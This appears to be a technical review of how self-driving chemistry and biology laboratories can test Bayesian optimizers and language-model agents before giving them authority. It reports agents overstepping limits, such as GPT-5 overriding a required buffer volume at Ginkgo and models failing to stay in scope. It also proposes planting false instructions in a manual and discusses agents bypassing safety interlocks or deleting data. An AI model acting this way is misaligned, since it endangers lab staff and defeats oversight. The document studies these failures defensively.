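The extra measurement has to be independent of the one it checks. The A-Lab's neural network and its refinement program both worked from the same X-ray pattern, so agreement between them added little evidence. Measuring the powder's elemental composition would help, and several learned societies require this for new materials. But this measurement gives only an average if the powder is a mixture, and it cannot show how the atoms are arranged. The corrected A-Lab article suggests adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

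Experts can also rank experiments without seeing how the selector scored them. The chemist would give colleagues the full measurements for a mixture of chosen and rejected conditions, then compare their ranking with the selector's pair by pair. For A, B and C, a ranking by true value agrees with a ranking by yield on all three pairs. Adding D creates three more pairs, and the rankings disagree on all of them, so agreement drops to three out of six, no better than chance. The mixture has to include rejected conditions because a yield optimizer would pass over C, the best of the four, in favour of D. The method fails if the experts' judgement has the same flaw as the objective, as it would if everyone in the group had learned to judge a reaction by its yield.

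A third test is to plant candidates that should score well but are worthless. This tests the scoring, though planted proposals can also be used to measure a reviewer's attention. The A-Lab could make the ordinary disordered oxide of magnesium and nickel, label it as an attempt at the ordered one, and see whether the software reports a success. In the vial laboratory, someone could mix a sample with plenty of product and 20 per cent impurity. An objective based on yield alone would fail because it ignores impurity, so the test is more useful when the objective is supposed to cover purity, or when a language-model agent is working from a written goal such as "find a process we could sell".

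If the system rejects all 20 planted samples, it could still accept up to about 14 per cent of similar ones, and far more of the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

Many laboratories already have another source of evidence in the chemist's overrides. Each override records that the chemist preferred something else to the selector's choice. If the chemist knows the likely impurities and cancels D in favour of C, then 88 − 3w must exceed 94 − 20w, so w is greater than 0.35. That single override rules out the optimizer's own objective, which no number of rising yields could do. It helps only if the chemist writes down the reason, since the chemist might also have cancelled D because the catalyst had run out.

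The laboratory has to study the chemist's overrides before it removes the approval gate, because there will be none afterwards. There may be no published study that does this for a self-driving laboratory, or that tries blind ranking or planted samples in one. A chemist who approves everything leaves no overrides to study, and frequent overrides may only mean that the chemist is too cautious. To check whether this is so, the laboratory can run some of the cancelled experiments, if they are safe, and have someone other than the chemist measure the products. If these are as pure as the products of the approved experiments, that counts in favour of the objective.

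## Testing a selector before it is given authority

Even with a sound objective, a laboratory still has to find out how well its selector meets that objective. Suppose the vial laboratory wants to test a new optimizer before letting it run alone. It can do this in three ways, each riskier than the one before. In a replay, the laboratory tests the selector on results it already has. In shadow running, the selector makes proposals while people choose the experiments. In a capped live trial, the selector runs a small number of experiments itself.

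### Measures of performance

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, propose seven measures: degree of autonomy, operating lifetime, throughput, precision, material use, the range of conditions the laboratory can reach, and optimization efficiency. Most describe the equipment, and only optimization efficiency directly tests the selector. Of the 17 studies they surveyed, 65 per cent did not compare their algorithm with anything.

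Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, define the two usual measures of optimization efficiency. Both compare the selector with a reference strategy, such as choosing conditions at random:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference needs to reach a target / experiments the selector needs

enhancement factor = selector's best result after n experiments / reference's best result after n experiments

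Suppose the target is a yield of 85 per cent, and 2 per cent of the possible conditions reach it. A random search has an even chance of finding one of them after about 35 vials, because 0.98³⁵ is just under one half. If the new optimizer typically needs seven vials, its acceleration factor is 35/7, or 5. If the best yield from random search after seven vials is 68 per cent, the optimizer's enhancement factor is 85/68, or 1.25.

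The enhancement factor depends heavily on the chemistry. If a typical condition yields 60 per cent and the best one 90, no selector can score above 1.5 against random choice. Adesiji and colleagues therefore prefer the acceleration factor for comparing algorithms, although its value depends on the target.

Acceleration factors in the reviewed studies ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Only 40 per cent of the 111 papers first examined reported a direct benchmark, so the typical figure for all self-driving laboratories may be lower.

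### The choice of reference

An acceleration factor means little unless the reader knows which reference strategy it was measured against. The table shows results that Adesiji and colleagues collected for one kind of problem, making a structure tougher by varying four design features.

| Selector | Reference | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimizer | Regular grid, with the grid's best result as the target | 18 |
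| The same optimizer | Regular grid, with the optimizer's best result as the target | 56.25 |
| Three other Bayesian optimizers | Random choice | 2, 4 and 8 |
| Bayesian optimizer that retunes itself | Standard Bayesian optimizer | 1.42 |

The first two rows describe the same optimizer, and changing the target tripled its score. The last row's figure is the smallest but may be the most impressive, because the reference was already a good optimizer.

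Acceleration factors for the same target can be multiplied and divided. If a new selector is six times as fast as random choice and a standard optimizer is five times as fast, the new one is only 1.2 times as fast as the standard one. A laboratory that already has the standard optimizer should use the factor of 1.2 to judge the new selector.

The reference method must also be tested fairly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, and that many reported improvements shrink or disappear once researchers tune the baseline as carefully as the new method. Random choice needs no tuning, but it should be repeated because its results can vary. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review from ecology, reports that random sampling's performance varied by up to 13 per cent between studies with the same data and settings.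 It also cites cases in which methods that chose their own samples did no better than random ones.

Random choice is still the most common reference for self-driving laboratories. A recent materials study, *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), calculates both factors against it. But if the selector will take over from a chemist, the laboratory also needs to know how well the chemist does. Adesiji and colleagues describe a test that compared 50 expert chemists with a Bayesian optimizer on the yield of one reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimizer was ahead on average by the fifteenth, so the result depended on how long the test ran.

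### Replay on archived data

A replay tests the selector on archived results without running new experiments, so even a terrible choice does no harm. The software hides the results from the selector, which picks a condition, receives the archived result for it and picks again. The laboratory counts how many picks the selector needs to reach the target, then repeats the replay from different starting points.

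The archive must contain a result for every condition the selector might pick. The optimizer in the vial laboratory might pick 93 °C, 2.1 per cent catalyst and 47 minutes, a combination nobody has run. The laboratory could restrict it to a grid of five temperatures, five loadings and four times, and fill the archive by running all 100 combinations in two days. However, the temperatures would be 20 degrees apart, so the replay couldn't show whether the optimizer would find a narrow peak at 93 °C. A model could fill the gaps instead, but the optimizer's score would then depend partly on the model's predictions.

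Old campaigns also make a poor archive if an earlier optimizer chose the experiments, because most of the results come from good conditions. Random picks then do unusually well, and the selector has few chances to make a bad choice. A replay can't reveal a leaking needle or a bursting vial, and an archive with one result per condition can't show how much repeated measurements vary. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) suggests adding artificial drift to simulated tests to see how much the selector's performance suffers.

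Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, replayed 107 groups of results from six public tables of experiments on droplets and tiny particles, then shuffled the results among the conditions and replayed them again. If a selector keeps its advantage after the shuffle, the advantage can't come from learning the chemistry. For example, a selector that never repeats a condition will beat one that does, even when the results are meaningless.

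None of the rules that Zhang tested for choosing the first measurements passed this check. One strategy for the whole search did pass, reaching its target in 2.80 measurements on average, compared with 3.31 for the reference method, an acceleration factor of about 1.2. On harder targets it needed 5.72, compared with 11.35 for random choice, a factor of about 2. Zhang also found that a model's accuracy on randomly held-out data did not predict how well it would choose experiments, so a selector's choices need to be tested as well as its forecasts.

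### The Toronto replay

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a replay in which their Toronto agent chose wells from archived campaign data covering all 28 wells on the plate: six oxidants at four loadings each, and four controls. A simulator replaced the instrument and returned the archived file for a well only after the agent selected it. For two wells with no usable data, it returned the failed measurement.

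The agent succeeded if it named the well with the most product, which contained potassium permanganate at the highest loading. The group planned three campaigns at each of nine injection budgets, but ran only one at 20 injections and one at 28 to save money, for a total of 23 campaigns.

| Budget (injections) | Campaigns | Found the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
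| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. This acceleration factor of about 2 would save nearly two hours of instrument time. The agent spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning per campaign at budgets of 8 to 24 injections. With 12 or more injections, it also ranked all six oxidants correctly every time.

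With the full budget of 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order, although it had been instructed to minimise injections. It did not reach the best well until its 21st injection, later than random selection would on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent searches selectively when injections are scarce and aims for broad coverage when they are not, but they ran only one campaign at this budget. A laboratory should therefore test a selector with the same budget the selector will have in use.

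Liu and colleagues draw cautious conclusions from the replay. They ran at most three campaigns per budget, on one plate with one model, Claude Opus 5, and did not compare the agent with a tuned Bayesian optimizer or any other informed strategy. At a budget of eight, the agent succeeded in all three campaigns, but this is weak evidence. An agent with a true success rate of 37 per cent would succeed three times in a row 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is only 37 per cent. Combining all 14 campaigns with budgets of eight or more raises the bound to 81 per cent, but only for this plate.

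Random order is also a weak reference here, because the agent knew which oxidant and loading each well contained. A fixed rule could use the same information by measuring one loading of each oxidant, then the other three loadings of whichever oxidant did best. In the group's published measurements, permanganate beats every other oxidant at every loading, so the rule, if it skipped failed wells, would always reach the best well within nine injections, and at about the seventh on average. This matches the agent's typical speed without any reasoning about chemistry, although such a rule is easy to devise after seeing the results.

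### Shadow running

In shadow running, the selector receives each new result from a working laboratory and records which experiment it would run next. A chemist chooses the real experiment without seeing the selector's proposal, because seeing it might lead them to agree out of automation bias. The selector can't cause an accident, but the laboratory still needs a chemist to make every choice.

The laboratory can count how many of the optimizer's proposals break its operating limits, and ask the chemist afterwards how many were dangerous or pointless. It can also test the optimizer's forecasts by having it predict, before each of the chemist's experiments, a range that should contain the yield 95 per cent of the time. If only 70 of 100 results fall inside their ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

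Shadow running doesn't show how the selector's proposals would have turned out when the chemist ran something else. Suppose the selector and the chemist agree on 40 of 100 vials, which have an average yield of 80 per cent. The chemist's other 60 vials average 70 per cent, so the chemist's overall average is 74 per cent. The selector's overall average could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if its 60 alternatives had all yielded nothing, to 92 per cent, if they had all yielded 100 per cent. The selector could be much better or much worse than the chemist, and a longer trial wouldn't settle the question if they kept disagreeing as often.

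The selector also starts each round from data the chemist has chosen. Left alone, it might spend a week searching a useless region, but the chemist's next experiment redirects it before the mistake can grow.

There may be no published shadow trial of a selector in a self-driving laboratory. The closest arrangement is what Volk and Abolhasani call piecewise operation, in which a person carries out the algorithm's choices and can filter out faulty ones. The laboratory then learns the outcome of every proposal the person accepts. The vial laboratory could do something similar by picking 20 of the 60 disputed proposals at random and running those that are safe. The results would give a fair estimate for the safe proposals it did not run.

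### A small live trial under caps

A live trial gives the selector real authority over a small campaign. The laboratory sets the target, operating limits and budget cap beforehand. In the vial laboratory, the optimizer might get 30 vials, costing at most £480, while the chemist stays in the building.

The main results are the number of vials it takes to reach the target and the best yield when the cap is reached. The laboratory should also record failed vials and every human intervention. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) suggests counting the commands that instruments complete without human input. Volk and Abolhasani also suggest reporting how long a laboratory has run with and without help. One of their reactors could run for a month if someone replaced an ingredient every two days, but for only two days if nobody did, a difference that a one-afternoon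 trial would not have shown.

To calculate an acceleration factor, the laboratory must run a second campaign with the reference strategy. Adesiji and colleagues consider this the most informative kind of benchmark, because new experiments include the noise and equipment faults that a replay leaves out. In one such test, on gold nanoparticles, random choice sometimes met three of the four objectives in 30 experiments, but only the optimizer met the last.

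A single pair of campaigns can still mislead. If the optimizer were no better than random choice, it would win one pair half the time, but it would win all five of five pairs only about 3 per cent of the time. Five pairs of 30 vials would take six days. The robot should alternate between the two campaigns so that an ageing catalyst affects both equally.

The laboratory also needs to know how much its measurements vary, since a three-point lead means little if results from identical vials differ by five points. Volk and Abolhasani found that 71 per cent of the studies they surveyed gave no figure for precision. They recommend repeating one condition and running random conditions between the repeats, because back-to-back repeats can give a biased estimate of precision.

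A short trial provides little evidence about rare accidents, and it may test the selector when its advantage over random choice is greatest. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the enhancement factor peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then declined as random choice caught up. The vial laboratory has three variables, so the peak would come between 30 and 60 vials.

### What a pass licenses

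A selector that passes these tests is efficient on this kind of problem under this objective. That is a good reason to let it choose the next vial for similar reactions, within the search space and roughly the budget tested. The tests didn't cover raising the temperature ceiling, changing how the robot fills the vials or rewriting the objective, so passing them is no reason to let the selector make those decisions.

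## Language-model agents and bounded optimizers need different evidence

Efficiency tests work for both kinds of selector, but the two can fail in different ways. A Bayesian optimizer that passes a replay can still choose a poor vial. A language-model agent can do the same, and it can also reinterpret the goal, call the wrong tool, misread a measurement or follow an instruction in a document it retrieves. A laboratory therefore needs more evidence, much of it of a different kind, before letting an agent work alone.

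### Examining choices in advance

The optimizer in the vial laboratory can vary only temperature, catalyst loading and reaction time. In steps of 5 °C, half a percentage point and 10 minutes, its search space contains 17 × 10 × 12, or 2,040, combinations. A chemist with a spreadsheet can estimate the pressure for all of them before the optimizer runs. If pressure always rises with each variable, the chemist needs to check only the highest settings, which are 120 °C, 5 per cent catalyst and two hours. If the vial can withstand the pressure at those settings, no choice the optimizer makes can burst it.

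The chemist could still overlook a toxic by-product or a danger between two steps of the grid. But the space stays the same until a person changes the declared ranges.

A laboratory can also rerun an optimizer exactly. Some of the optimizer's choices depend on random numbers, which software generates from a starting number called a random seed. Given the same seed, data and software, the optimizer should propose the same experiments. If it proposes something odd, the chemist can rerun the calculation with one setting changed and see whether the proposal disappears.

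Now suppose an agent controls the same robot and has the written goal "find a process we could sell". With only 10 commands, a 20-step campaign has 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the temperatures, the volumes and any code the agent writes. Nobody can check all of these beforehand, so the laboratory can only test a sample of the agent's behaviour and enforce limits outside the agent, as Liu and colleagues did in Toronto.

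Much of this difference comes from the agent's permissions, not the language model. If the agent may submit only three numbers within the declared ranges, it can do no more to a vial than the optimizer can, and the chemist's 2,040 estimates cover both. The agent could still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

### Staying within scope

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an agent with narrow permissions of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies.

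Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the instructions for the instruments. GPT-5 completed a digital form with fixed rules on plate layout, controls, repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Software rejected any design that broke these rules. The group generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail the check.

Two flawed plates out of 480 got through. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a basic buffer to make room for other reagents, so the mixtures exceeded the 20-microlitre limit. In the other, its code used the wrong factor to convert nanolitres to microlitres, and each well contained only glucose and ribose. The 95 per cent upper bound on the flaw rate is therefore about 1.3 per cent, which is acceptable when a flaw only wastes a plate. OpenAI gives a total of 580 plates, but the published count of flaws covers only the 480.

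The buffer error deserves attention despite the low rate. The rules were supposed to define a closed space, but they had a gap, which the agent used and the group later closed. The same gap would have been harmless with an optimizer that varied only the other reagents, because it would never have changed the buffer. Before an agent uses such a form, the laboratory should submit designs that break each rule in turn and confirm that the software rejects them.

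Agents departed from instructions much more often in an earlier test on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) describe AILA, their system of agents that write code to control the microscope and analyse its images. They tested it with four language models on AFMBench, their set of 100 tasks performed on the real instrument. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 65 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent for GPT-3.5.

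For GPT-4o, the group reported faulty code at 21.7 per cent and failure to follow instructions at 15 per cent. These and two smaller categories add up to 38.3 per cent, but the group gives the total error rate as 29 per cent. Some failures may have been counted under several causes, but that wouldn't explain why the total is lower than the 35 per cent of attempts that failed. All four models date from 2024, so the figures are poor evidence about a current agent, though the test is still useful.

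The problem persists in newer models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests.

### Agents that choose their own variables

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its agents far more freedom than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and *Nature* published a later version in November 2026. A user requests an experiment in ordinary language, and six kinds of agent divide the work, which includes searching the literature, writing the procedure, turning it into code and scheduling more than 20 instruments.

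In one campaign, the agents tried to improve a method of building DNA one unit at a time with an enzyme. Working without a declared search space, they compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant, and then raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield per step rose from 93.0 to 98.0 per cent over four revisions. In the fifth revision they shortened the reaction, and they stopped after the yield fell slightly.

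An optimizer restricted to concentrations could not have added the surfactant. The freedom to add it also meant that a safety officer could not have reviewed the campaign's conditions in advance. An agent did check each procedure against the reagents in stock, which set one limit. A laboratory can examine that stock even if it can't list the procedures. Forty reagents make 780 pairs, which a chemist could screen for dangerous combinations, but they also make 9,880 groups of three, which would take longer.

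The stock list protects the laboratory only if the agent can't add to it. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new reagents, but people decided which to buy.

### Repeated runs

AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robotic workstation, has had one of the more systematic tests of repeatability. According to R&D World, the researchers tested 20 configurations of its agents, running each ten times, on five experiments that ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates. The final version always produced instructions that the workstation could load for the first four experiments, but it occasionally had problems with the fifth. The robot fully executed only two of the five experiments.

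Instructions can load correctly and still describe the wrong experiment. An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved its results considerably but overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that ruined the timing of one experiment. Repeating the test ten times is a good start, but ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

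A laboratory should also reword the request between runs, because Mandal and colleagues found that small changes in prompt structure could substantially change GPT-4o's performance. An optimizer doesn't have this sensitivity because it receives numbers. Long campaigns need their own test too, since the AutoLabs team found that a language model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew. The team responded by dividing the work among several agents, each of which starts a task with its own instructions.

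Text from outside the conversation can also change what an agent does. Giving AutoLabs access to earlier validated procedures improved its results in one configuration but worsened them in another, apparently because some of the retrieved text was irrelevant or contradictory. A laboratory could test this by putting a false instruction, such as a temperature above the operating limit, into a copy of an instrument manual and recording whether the agent follows it.

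Running all these repeats on real equipment would take too long. *ChemWorld* (2026), which offers simulated chemistry for testing agents, notes that scarce samples, limited instrument access and slow experiments restrict closely matched repeats in physical laboratories. The sensible compromise is to run most repeats in simulation and a few on the equipment to test what the simulation leaves out.

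### Recognising hazards

An agent that writes procedures needs to recognise hazards because it may propose something nobody has examined, whereas a bounded optimizer doesn't need to if people have already examined its search space.

The main test of this ability is *LabSafety Bench*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024). Its latest version has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, with 3,128 open-ended tasks based on the scenarios. The group tested 19 models, none newer than early 2025. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 86.55 per cent.

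The models did worse when they had to read about a laboratory procedure, such as heating flammable solvents in open containers, and come up with their own list of what could go wrong. No model scored above 70 per cent. The average score was about 70 per cent for the most common hazards but only 53 per cent for mistakes in carrying out the procedure. Those mistakes matter a good deal when an agent is doing the work.

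The small model GPT-4o-mini had the highest score for finding hazards, 67.85 per cent, largely because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. A laboratory that scores agents only on the hazards they find will therefore favour one that warns about everything, and staff would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

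Models were better at predicting the consequences of an action, with a top score of 85.85 per cent. It may therefore help to ask an agent to predict the result of each step before running it, as well as to list general dangers. Adding reference material was less promising because it often lowered scores.

Even a high score on LabSafety Bench would not show that an agent can operate equipment safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led earlier tests on materials-science questions, but Mandal and colleagues found that it performed much worse than GPT-4o when operating a microscope. A poor score is a good reason to withhold authority, but an agent that scores well still needs to be tested on the laboratory's own procedures.

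### Failed tools and odd results

*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that make biological experiments deviate from their written plans, including silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. An ordinary optimizer can't identify any of these from a yield. If the sampling needle leaks, the optimizer receives a low yield and scores the conditions as poor.

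Language-model agents have an advantage over bounded optimizers in that they can point out experimental problems for staff to fix. In the first round at Ginkgo, variation between identical mixtures on the same plate exceeded 40 per cent, and GPT-5 flagged this as a problem in its notes. Staff then diluted some reagents so that the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that had been forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17 per cent. A Bayesian optimizer might have estimated the noise correctly and allowed for it throughout the campaign without prompting anyone to check the reagents.

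While preparing a test for particular DNA sequences, AutoDNA's agents found that their own code omitted a liquid transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. They also added a command to close the tubes during heating, though the request had not mentioned this step. If the heater is busy, the system can use another instrument that holds the same temperature.

*AgentChemist* (2026) describes agents that monitor a reaction and adjust to its state. A program that follows a fixed sequence could do this only if its author had anticipated each change. The agents carried out titrations and weighed solids, and the system ran for up to eight hours without human intervention.

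An agent can notice a problem and still explain it wrongly. The Google agent noticed a real fault when its dilutions failed, but it blamed poor mixing, and an operator found the cause on video. An agent's explanations can also be useful when it has no authority to act on them. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 contributed by writing notes, and people changed the reagents. An agent could therefore have broad permission to report odd results but still need approval to alter a procedure.

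A laboratory has to be careful about rewarding persistence when an instrument is unavailable. Moving a sample from a busy heater to an idle one is useful, but looking for another way to heat the sample after a safety interlock has tripped is dangerous. Tests of tool failure should include both cases, with error messages that make the cause clear in some runs and unclear in others.

### Knowing when to ask, and whom

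An agent can reduce its mistakes by asking a person when a request is ambiguous, but only if the person knows the answer. When non-experts answered AutoLabs' questions, its results were less accurate than when it proceeded on its own judgement. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) describes a partnership in which human experts guide the strategy and the agent handles the details. The tests support that arrangement only when the person is an expert.

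This is awkward for AutoDNA, which aims to serve non-specialists. A user who asks for a DNA test may be unable to answer a question about enzyme concentrations. The question should go to the laboratory's staff, whose work is easy to overlook in descriptions of the system. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its reagents, replenished its supplies, interpreted some results and helped after a few equipment failures.

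Those few failures matter because the experiments are so long. 中村 (Nakamura, 2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports that AutoDNA performed 11,382 instrument operations to write data into DNA and read it back without error. If one failed operation ended such a run, operations could fail no more than about once in 16,000 attempts for the run to have an even chance of finishing. Long runs therefore need either extremely reliable equipment or a good way to recover from faults, and recovering from some faults required calling a person.

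Turner also reports that Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned in an interview with *Nature* whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. His doubt seems justified, because completing thousands of operations shows that the system can carry out a long plan, but not that it would stop and ask if given a plan it shouldn't carry out.

A laboratory can test whether an agent asks questions at the right times by giving it a mixture of clear and ambiguous requests. If it asks about 18 of 20 ambiguous requests and 2 of 20 clear ones, its timing is probably sensible. If it asks about all 40, the chemist has to make every decision and will soon be approving them without reading. An optimizer never asks questions, so its builders have to decide beforehand when it must stop, for instance after three failed vials in a row.

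### Whether agents learn from results

A language-model agent may choose good experiments without learning much from them. Language models are trained on a great deal of published chemistry, so an agent can often suggest sound reaction conditions before seeing any data. This helps with familiar reactions but will help less when the chemistry is new.

In the disguised dye-mixing task at Livermore, the agent had little published knowledge to rely on and still beat the Bayesian optimizer. That suggests an agent can make good use of feedback, although one run per target is weak evidence.

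The Ginkgo campaign tested far more mixtures, but it is harder to interpret. The results improved from round to round, but so did almost every other part of the setup. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Any of these changes could have caused the jump in performance that followed.

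The fifth round gives cleaner evidence because the group used an approach similar to the fourth round's, and both cost and output improved again. However, it tested 4,244 mixtures, compared with 3,211 in the fourth, and the best of a larger number tends to be better even without any learning. No Bayesian optimizer was run with the same reagents for comparison. Kumar and colleagues describe Flex-Cat, which used Bayesian optimization for three catalysis campaigns totaling 680 experiments, but the chemistry is too different to say which selector was more efficient.

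The objective at Ginkgo was also unusually easy to measure. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* explains that the team chose a protein that glows green because it gives a fast, unambiguous signal. Success with that signal is weak evidence that an agent would interpret a crowded spectrum correctly.

A variation on Zhang's shuffled replay can distinguish an agent's prior knowledge from its learning from the yields. The laboratory gives the agent only shuffled yields but scores its choices by the true ones, so any success must come from prior knowledge. The laboratory should also run a Bayesian optimizer on the same archive, because the agent's extra freedom is justified only if it can do something the optimizer cannot.

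### Criteria for each kind of selector

No established standard sets out what each kind of selector must demonstrate before promotion. The evidence from these systems suggests the following criteria.

| Criterion | Bounded optimizer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope compliance | People have examined the declared space, including its extremes, and software rejects everything outside it | Software stops deliberate attempts to break each limit, and the agent rarely makes such attempts in long campaigns |
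| Repeatability | The same data, software and random seed produce the same proposals | Repeated runs with a reworded goal all stay within limits and reach compatible conclusions |
| Hazard recognition | Not required, if people have identified the hazards in the space | The agent finds planted hazards in the laboratory's own procedures, with few false warnings |
| Handling of failed tools | The campaign stops when a reading is missing, impossible or out of date | The agent reports planted faults, does not invent a result and does not work around a safety block |
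| Knowing when to ask | Fixed rules stop the campaign and name the person to call | The agent asks about planted ambiguities, proceeds when a request is clear and asks someone competent |

A bounded optimizer can pass most of these tests in a day, because much of the work is checking a file and rerunning a program. A language-model agent needs many trials, and the results apply only to the model version tested.

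To measure scope compliance, the laboratory should count attempted breaches as well as successful ones. Suppose an agent tries to exceed a limit in 5 per cent of its proposals and the checking software misses 1 per cent of those. One proposal in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.01) will then breach a limit and reach the equipment. At 50 vials a day, that is one every 40 days. The true rate could be higher, because an agent that keeps revising a rejected proposal may eventually find a version the software misses.

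Passing four of the criteria should not make up for failing the fifth. An agent that recognises every hazard but invents readings when an instrument fails is still unfit to run overnight. However, the required score can depend on the work. For example, an agent that only measures finished samples hardly needs to recognise a runaway reaction.

### An agent that supervises an optimizer

A laboratory can combine the two kinds of selector, as Möller and colleagues did with an agent that writes and oversees Bayesian optimization campaigns. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues use the term "hybrid laboratory" for a different combination, that of AI decisions with sustained human oversight. They expect this arrangement to be the most practical in the near term, and a laboratory could well adopt both combinations.

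In the vial laboratory, the combination might work as follows:

1. The chemist describes the goal, and the agent drafts a file with the objective, the variables, their ranges and the budget.
2. Software compares the ranges with the operating limits, and the chemist approves the file.
3. The software locks the file, and the optimizer chooses vials within it.
4. The agent reads the results and looks for failed samples, drift and anything else the yield does not reveal.
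5. If the agent wants to change the file, it drafts a new one, and the chemist has to approve that too.

The optimizer's criteria apply to the third step, where the chemist can examine the declared space and rerun the choices no matter who or what drafted the file. The agent's criteria apply to the other steps. Recognizing hazards matters most in the first step, when the agent proposes the ranges, and handling failed tools matters most in the fourth. Knowing when to ask matters throughout. A unit error such as the one at Ginkgo could make every later choice wrong, so fixed, tested software should do the unit conversions.

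Even with the file locked and the approved limits unchanged, the agent can still influence the optimizer by deleting data. Suppose six vials above 100 °C give yields of about 20 per cent, but the agent wrongly decides that the samples were faulty and deletes the results. With no data from that region, the optimizer's forecast drifts back towards its baseline, perhaps to 55 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the best yield so far is 62 per cent, the expected improvement there rises from almost nothing to about 0.8 percentage points, and the optimizer may return to conditions that have already failed.

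The laboratory can detect this because the optimizer is repeatable. The laboratory keeps all the original measurements and runs the optimizer from the same random seed with and without the six results. Any difference in the next proposal comes from the agent's decision to exclude those results. A chemist can then inspect the vials and decide whether the samples were faulty.

The agent should therefore need approval to exclude a result, widen a range or change the objective. It can pause the campaign and call someone without approval, since an unnecessary pause usually wastes only machine time. Even that permission requires checking what a pause does to vials already being heated.

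## Moving a trusted system to new chemicals, instruments or goals

Suppose the optimizer in the vial laboratory has passed its tests and now runs experiments overnight, and the company then asks for a different product. The optimizer keeps its authority unless someone takes it away, even though much of the evidence for granting that authority came from the old reaction.

### Which evidence survives which change

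Five kinds of evidence can support a selector's authority:

- execution reliability, evidence that the machines do what they are told
- the constraint model, meaning whatever the laboratory uses to predict danger, from a chemist's spreadsheet to a Gaussian process
- the validity of the objective, evidence that a high score is worth having
- the selector's efficiency
- the incident record

In the table, evidence that "weakens" needs a fresh check before it counts in full, and evidence that "lapses" has to be collected again.

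| Change | Execution reliability | Constraint model | Validity of the objective | Selector efficiency | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical space | Weakens: new liquids may clog or foam | Lapses: heat and gas release differ | Weakens: new by-products may matter | Weakens: the best conditions may move | Weakens: it still covers robot collisions, but not the new chemistry |
| Instrument | Lapses for the new device: nobody has tested it here | Weakens: sensors and heaters may respond differently | Weakens: the same number may measure something else | Weakens: noise and bias change | Weakens: old runs did not use the device |
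| Objective | Carries over: the machines do the same work | Carries over: pressure does not depend on the goal | Lapses: the checks concerned the old goal | Weakens: other conditions now score best | Weakens: the search moves to less familiar conditions |
| Model or software version | Carries over, if the instrument software is unchanged | Carries over, if the limits sit outside the selector | Carries over for a fixed formula; weakens for a written goal, which a new model may interpret differently | Lapses: a different selector makes the choices | Lapses, unless the change cannot affect safety |
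| Site | Weakens: the installation and supplies differ | Weakens: cooling and ventilation may differ | Carries over, if the new site wants the same thing | Weakens: reagents and calibration differ | Weakens: staff and routines differ |

These entries are judgements about how each kind of evidence works. There may be no published study that measures how much of that evidence still applies after each change.

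A change of site is easy to underestimate because the robot and the chemistry can be identical at both sites. The old site's clean record may have depended on a technician who checked every cap by hand. The law firm Fisher Phillips' guide *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* explains that even personnel changes can require a formal safety review at a chemical plant.

### A substrate that releases more heat

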